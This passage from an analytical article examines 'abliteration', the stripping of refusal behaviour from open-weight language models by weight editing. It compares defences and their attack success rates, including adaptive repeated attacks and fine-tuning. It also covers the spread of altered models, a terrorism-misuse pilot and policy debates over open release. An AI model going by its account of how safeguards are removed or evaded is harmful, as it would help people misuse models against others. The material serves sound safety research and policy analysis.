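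The paper proves a general version of this limit, but the limit concerns angles, and the decoy and the real signal appear together on harmful requests. Only experiments can show whether the model still refuses. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.8%, and it was below 10% on all six main models. One run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, but finding good settings for a model takes several runs. Llama 3 8B lost 1.3 points on MMLU and became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

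Brugere and colleagues, a team at the bank JPMorgan Chase, tried to remove the difference that the attacker measures. INSEP fine-tunes a model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, while training it to keep its original refusals and harmless answers. It measures how far apart the two groups are by

d = (difference between the averages)² / (sum of the variances)

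Suppose the averages along the direction are 3 and 1, and each group has a variance of 0.5. Then d = 2²/1 = 4. Halving every activation halves the difference and quarters the variances, so d is still 1²/0.25 = 4. To lower d, the model therefore has to make the groups overlap, because shrinking all its activations by the same factor leaves d unchanged.

The team compared INSEP with six other defences under five attacks on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen 2.5 7B, INSEP cut the average harm score under the original attack from 0.80 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's MMLU score barely changed, and it refused harmless requests slightly more often. INSEP also had the best combined score on all eight models.

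INSEP's lead is probably smaller than the main comparison suggests. One of the attacks supplies the opening words of an agreeable answer, and only INSEP trains against that. The other methods used their published settings, and some improved greatly when Brugere and colleagues searched for better ones on Qwen 2.5 7B. The best reached 0.763, still below INSEP's 0.864. Muhamed's decoys came out after the team had run its tests, so there is no direct comparison with INSEP.

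#### Attackers who respond to the defence

Someone who downloads a defended model can study it and keep attacking it. Muhamed and colleagues tested this with an attacker who measured and removed new directions in up to eight rounds. They also used a public tool that automatically searches for an effective weight edit. Their comparison includes two other trained defences, RepBend and Circuit Breakers, which change how a model internally represents harmful requests.

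| Llama 3 8B | Directional ablation | Automated tool | Repeated attack, worst round | Harmless look-alike requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.1% | 88.7% | not reported | 94.8% |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| Decoy directions | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

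The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. Every defence that almost stopped ordinary ablation let through more than half of the harmful requests under the repeated attack. The figures for decoys come from two versions of that defence. The 65% is for the version that spreads its decoys over more directions, which protects better against persistent attackers but less well against the simple attack.

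INSEP has not been tested in the same way. Its attackers could choose where and how strongly to edit the defended model, but they did not use optimisation to search it for a new direction. Their prompts also largely overlapped with those used to train the defence. Brugere and colleagues say that INSEP makes such attacks harder but not impossible.

A larger gap is fine-tuning, which the papers by Muhamed, Brugere and Agnihotri and their colleagues all leave out. Muhamed and colleagues argue that most people who strip refusal from open models use ready-made tools that need no training, which is a fair reason to defend against those tools first. But fine-tuning already cost only a few dollars in 2024, so anyone blocked from editing the weights can cheaply fine-tune the model instead. The decoy defence also works only if the attacker can't get the undefended version, so it can't protect a model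 whose original weights are already public.

Several training methods now largely stop the original attack in small models, so the claim that no safety training could do better is wrong about that attack. None of these studies shows that training can preserve refusal when an attacker adapts to the defence or fine-tunes the model.

### Keeping dangerous material out of training

All of these defences except the pretraining study try to protect refusal while leaving the model's harmful knowledge intact. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model learns less of it. This addresses the brittleness argument more directly, because removing refusal can't give the model knowledge it never learned.

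It also calls for a test of what the model can do once it stops refusing. Agnihotri and colleagues instead counted refusals, which fell under ablation in the version they trained only on safe text. But a model does little harm by answering a dangerous question if it knows nothing useful about the subject.

How much filtering can achieve depends on the skill. Hacking, for example, probably relies largely on general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

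Models trained on filtered data may also fail to recognise malicious use, such as a harmless-looking request that is one step of an attack missing from their training data. This matters most for models that still refuse, such as those a company runs on its own servers. Once someone has removed refusal from a downloaded copy, recognising the attack would do little to stop it, but the missing knowledge would still hinder the attacker.

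## The dispute over publication and open release

Arditi and his colleagues knew they were publishing a jailbreak. At the end of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they asked whether making it public did more good than harm, and gave two reasons for thinking it added no new risk. Other researchers had already shown that cheap fine-tuning on harmful examples undoes safety training. The developers of every model in the study had also released a base version without safety training. The team hoped that more evidence that safety training is brittle would help people decide whether to release more powerful models openly, and would encourage work on sturdier training.

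By June, Arditi and his co-authors had become more careful. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they granted that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open-weight models, but did not think it substantially changed the risks of releasing them. They also thought the risk of misuse might be fairly small for the models of 2024 but could soon become significant.

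The argument about fine-tuning is much stronger than the one about base models. Fine-tuning produces the same thing as the weight edit, a chat model that follows instructions and rarely refuses. A base model only continues the text it receives, so it is a poor substitute for an assistant, and some base models refuse a fair number of harmful requests anyway. The argument about base models also doesn't apply when a developer releases only the chat version.

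This defence is in some tension with the quarrel over credit. If Hendrycks and Zou were right that removing refusal required only a minus sign in code they had already published, then Arditi's team released very little that was new. The more original the weight edit was, the more responsibility the team bears for what people did with it. The team's two claims can still both be true, because a new method may only let people do what they could already do another way.

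### What people did with the method

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to the NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* on Michigan Public. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models now outnumber models on the site whose safeguards were removed in other ways.

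Automation probably explains much of the growth. In 2025 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free program that carries out the whole edit. He told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which users had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The newspaper's reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times). The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer.

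The main change since 2024 is that removing safeguards takes less skill; cost was never much of an obstacle. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that it once took an informed and persistent person, and that it is now much easier for an average person.

These figures are good evidence of demand but very weak evidence of harm. Weidmann's own numbers work out to roughly 3,700 downloads per model, but one user may download several versions, and automated systems download the same files repeatedly. People often upload one model in several sizes and compressed formats, and Hugging Face as a whole also grew over these years. The label also doesn't guarantee that a model will comply, since two of the eight edited models that Young tested still refused about half of his harmful requests.

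Nobody can see how people use most of these models, because the models run on users' own computers. The evidence Michigan Public reports is anecdotal. Several accounts on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended Weidmann's program to another who wanted help with scam calls. These posts show that people with bad intentions know about altered models, but not that a model made any crime possible or more damaging. Legitimate users include security researchers and police officers who want to simulate an attack.

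#### A test with terrorist requests

A 2026 pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, came closer to measuring harm. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. Two of the models were altered versions from public repositories, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests.

Two models are too few to represent thousands, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's own list. The ordinary models also refused less reliably than one might expect. Models complied 17% of the time on average when the testers stated a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when the testers made the same request but claimed to be researchers. Both averages appear to include the altered models, so the ordinary ones probably complied a little less often. The altered models therefore offer a large advantage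 to someone willing to lie about their reasons, but the ordinary models would still comply with many of that person's requests.

The organisation also tested whether the answers were useful. It ran web searches on the same requests to collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time, then compared the results with the models' answers. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons that went beyond the search results. At least 13 of those 15 models must have been unaltered.

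That comparison is the right one for judging what AI models add to a search engine, but it can't isolate what abliteration adds to fine-tuning. The organisation has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths, but its director, Adam Hadley, does not break them down by whether the model had been altered.

### Nanda's second thoughts

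In a later review of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda recalled that the team had discussed whether to publish, and that he had thought publishing was clearly fine. He had reasoned that anyone who really wanted a jailbroken model would fine-tune one, and that with open models, one such person could supply everyone else.

He wrote that he "was wrong on that one" because there turned out to be real demand. He guessed that the edit caught on because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people wrote good software libraries and tutorials for it. This mattered most to hobbyists with little computing power. By his count, Hugging Face had about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, three of which had more than 100,000 downloads each.

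He did not conclude that publishing had been a mistake. He thought the paper had made no big difference to the availability of jailbroken open models, which people would have had anyway. It had probably made people more aware of how fragile open models' safeguards are, but he did not know whether this had changed anything. He considered these effects fairly small compared with the paper's influence on research. It had more than 400 citations, had inspired at least some work inside all the frontier labs, and for a time was a common answer when he asked people what had drawn them to interpretability. That surprised him too, because he had thought it was already widely accepted that most concepts correspond to single directions.

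Nanda is judging his own project. His admission about demand is easier to believe because it goes against his interest, but his claim about what would have happened anyway is more convenient for him and needs closer scrutiny.

#### What publication added

The usual test is marginal risk, the risk that a publication or release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. If Arditi's team had kept the weight edit to themselves, fine-tuning a large model to remove refusal would still have cost a few dollars, and anyone could still have used a copy that one person had altered. Jailbroken versions of the best open models would very likely have existed anyway.

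Someone else might soon have found the method anyway, since its main components had already been published. Publication probably made the edit available sooner than it otherwise would have been.

Nanda's argument is weaker on how many altered models there are, how soon they appear and how many people use them. Fine-tuning takes training data and time, so fewer people would have altered minor models, and perhaps nobody would have had an altered version of a new model ready within 90 minutes. NCITE's finding that abliterated models outnumber models altered in other ways may mean that people switched from fine-tuning to a more convenient method, or that the convenience drew in people who would otherwise have done nothing. Determining which happened would require counting the models altered by fine-tuning before and after 2024 to see whether their growth slowed.

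The extra supply of altered models matters more for some harms than for others. A person planning a mass-casualty attack wants the most capable model available, and an altered version of that model would have existed anyway, so thousands of small altered models add little to this danger. A small model may be good enough for scams, abuse material or encouraging someone already inclined to violence, and ease of use matters more for these harms. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that the encouragement worried him more than the information. He described abliterated models responding with cheerful praise to a user's idea of building a bomb, and imagined the effect on someone with no other company.

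The team was probably right that the method did not substantially change the risks of open release, because fine-tuning had already created most of them. But in saying that it made refusal only "marginally" easier to remove, the team underestimated how many people would use it. Much of what made removal easier also came from later programmers, above all Weidmann.

### Who decides what a model refuses

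Some people reject the premise that removing refusal is a safety problem. In a comment on the April post, one reader argued that a model that does what its user asks is not misaligned, but at most out of line with its developer's policies. Nanda agreed that refusal had little to do with the threat of deceptive AI, which he cared about a great deal, but he thought it mattered for preventing misuse, especially once models could help terrorists make better weapons. The two views are compatible, since the reader was discussing how a model treats its user and Nanda was discussing the people that user might hurt.

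Weidmann takes the objection further. He compares AI to a search engine and told NPR that criminals use models because models are tools. He also dislikes a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, which he thinks creates a stifling intellectual climate. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their position will become permanent. He is working to keep his program available in case platforms such as Hugging Face take abliterated models down.

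His argument about power has some merit. A company that trains a model can always run it without safeguards, whatever it allows its customers to do, and refusals do sometimes block harmless work. The comparison with a search engine is less convincing, because more than half of the models in the terrorism pilot went beyond search results at least once. Concern about concentrated power is a reason to make models widely available, but it does not show that every capability is safe to release, including those that would let a few people kill a great many.

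Google told the Financial Times that every developer of open models faces the problem of abliteration, and that it puts its own models through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Such evaluations help only if they cover what a model can do after someone has removed its refusals, and Google did not say whether they do. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts Weidmann's program, said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps defenders. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company told The Irish Times' partner newspaper that Meta assesses its open models' capabilities before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk, unless it can reduce that risk enough.

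Of these positions, Meta's best fits the 2024 result. If anyone can remove refusal, a developer should judge an open model by what it can do and give little weight to what it declines to do. This approach depends on how honestly the company measures capability and where it sets the threshold for release.

#### Testing before release

Hadley wants to keep open weights. He points out that organisations choose them for privacy, cost and control, and that they let countries that will never build a leading AI laboratory run capable systems under their own laws. But he wants developers to try to remove the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks it may be right to restrict the release or not release the model at all. He would also place duties on the sites that host altered models and the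 companies that rent out computers to run them.

He adds that a model's size offers less protection than it seems to. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, is too large to run on any home computer. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as the largest model in Arditi's study. Someone with enough hardware could still remove the model's refusals and sell access to it from a country with permissive laws.

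Hadley said he knew of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind. OpenAI had done something close to it in 2025, when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity and published the results. That exercise measured what the model could do once its safeguards were gone, which is the more useful half of Hadley's proposal. The other half tests whether the safeguards can be removed, and the result is fairly predictable, since no published defence has withstood both attackers who adapt and ordinary fine-tuning.

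Stephen Casper and his co-authors, who study how to manage the risks of open-weight models, stress that these models cannot be recalled once they spread and that few safety tools exist for them. According to Michigan Public, the 2026 International AI Safety Report recommends that developers evaluate a model's potential for harm before releasing it, and notes that hosting platforms can limit access to models trained for harmful purposes. The report also warns that features useful in medicine or research can be used for harm, and that legitimate and malicious uses are hard to tell apart once the weights are public. This makes it hard for platforms to police abliterated models, since a researcher and a scammer may download the same file.

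*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of openness, assigned to each model based on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. That would give developers options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. But a limited first stage only gives developers time for testing, because they can't make a model less open once anyone can download its weights.

Marginal risk also matters when releasing an open model, but here the comparison is with the models already available. A new model adds little danger if equally capable ones are available, and much more if it is the first of its kind. The argument that fine-tuning could already remove refusal largely excuses publishing the edit, but it makes releasing a model with new dangerous abilities look worse, because it means that nobody should count on the safeguards.

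### What governments have done

*Beyond the Binary* examined rules in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. The question has become urgent in Washington but remains unsettled.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order requiring a framework for voluntary government tests of advanced models before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework that officials showed companies on 4 August covered only closed models and stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told the industry the same day that they were considering extending it to open-weight models. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models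 it covers among the things that remained unclear.

The framework's exclusion of open models is hard to defend on safety grounds. A company can repair or withdraw a closed model if problems emerge after release, so testing before release matters most for open models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) pointed out that the excluded models include the ones that worry Washington most, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The exclusion might also help smaller companies catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer hurdles. A voluntary American review would have had little influence over Chinese developers anyway.

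In late July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the US administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts trade with listed firms, and that Beijing was apparently considering export limits on its own open models. Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the United States had taken no such action against Chinese open-weight companies.

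The industry has lobbied hard against restrictions. In a letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, companies conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reported that the list of signatories grew to 77 and came to include Google, OpenAI and GitHub, but not Anthropic or Amazon. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models, in part because they lower the cost of AI (Dille, 2026).

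None of this reporting connects a government decision to Arditi's paper. The threatened measures against Chinese companies were meant to protect American investment and stop firms from copying American models by training on their output, which is unrelated to refusal. Congress has seen the technique's results, however. In late April 2026, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to House members, and one of them, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, said he was frightened by how readily available the material was.
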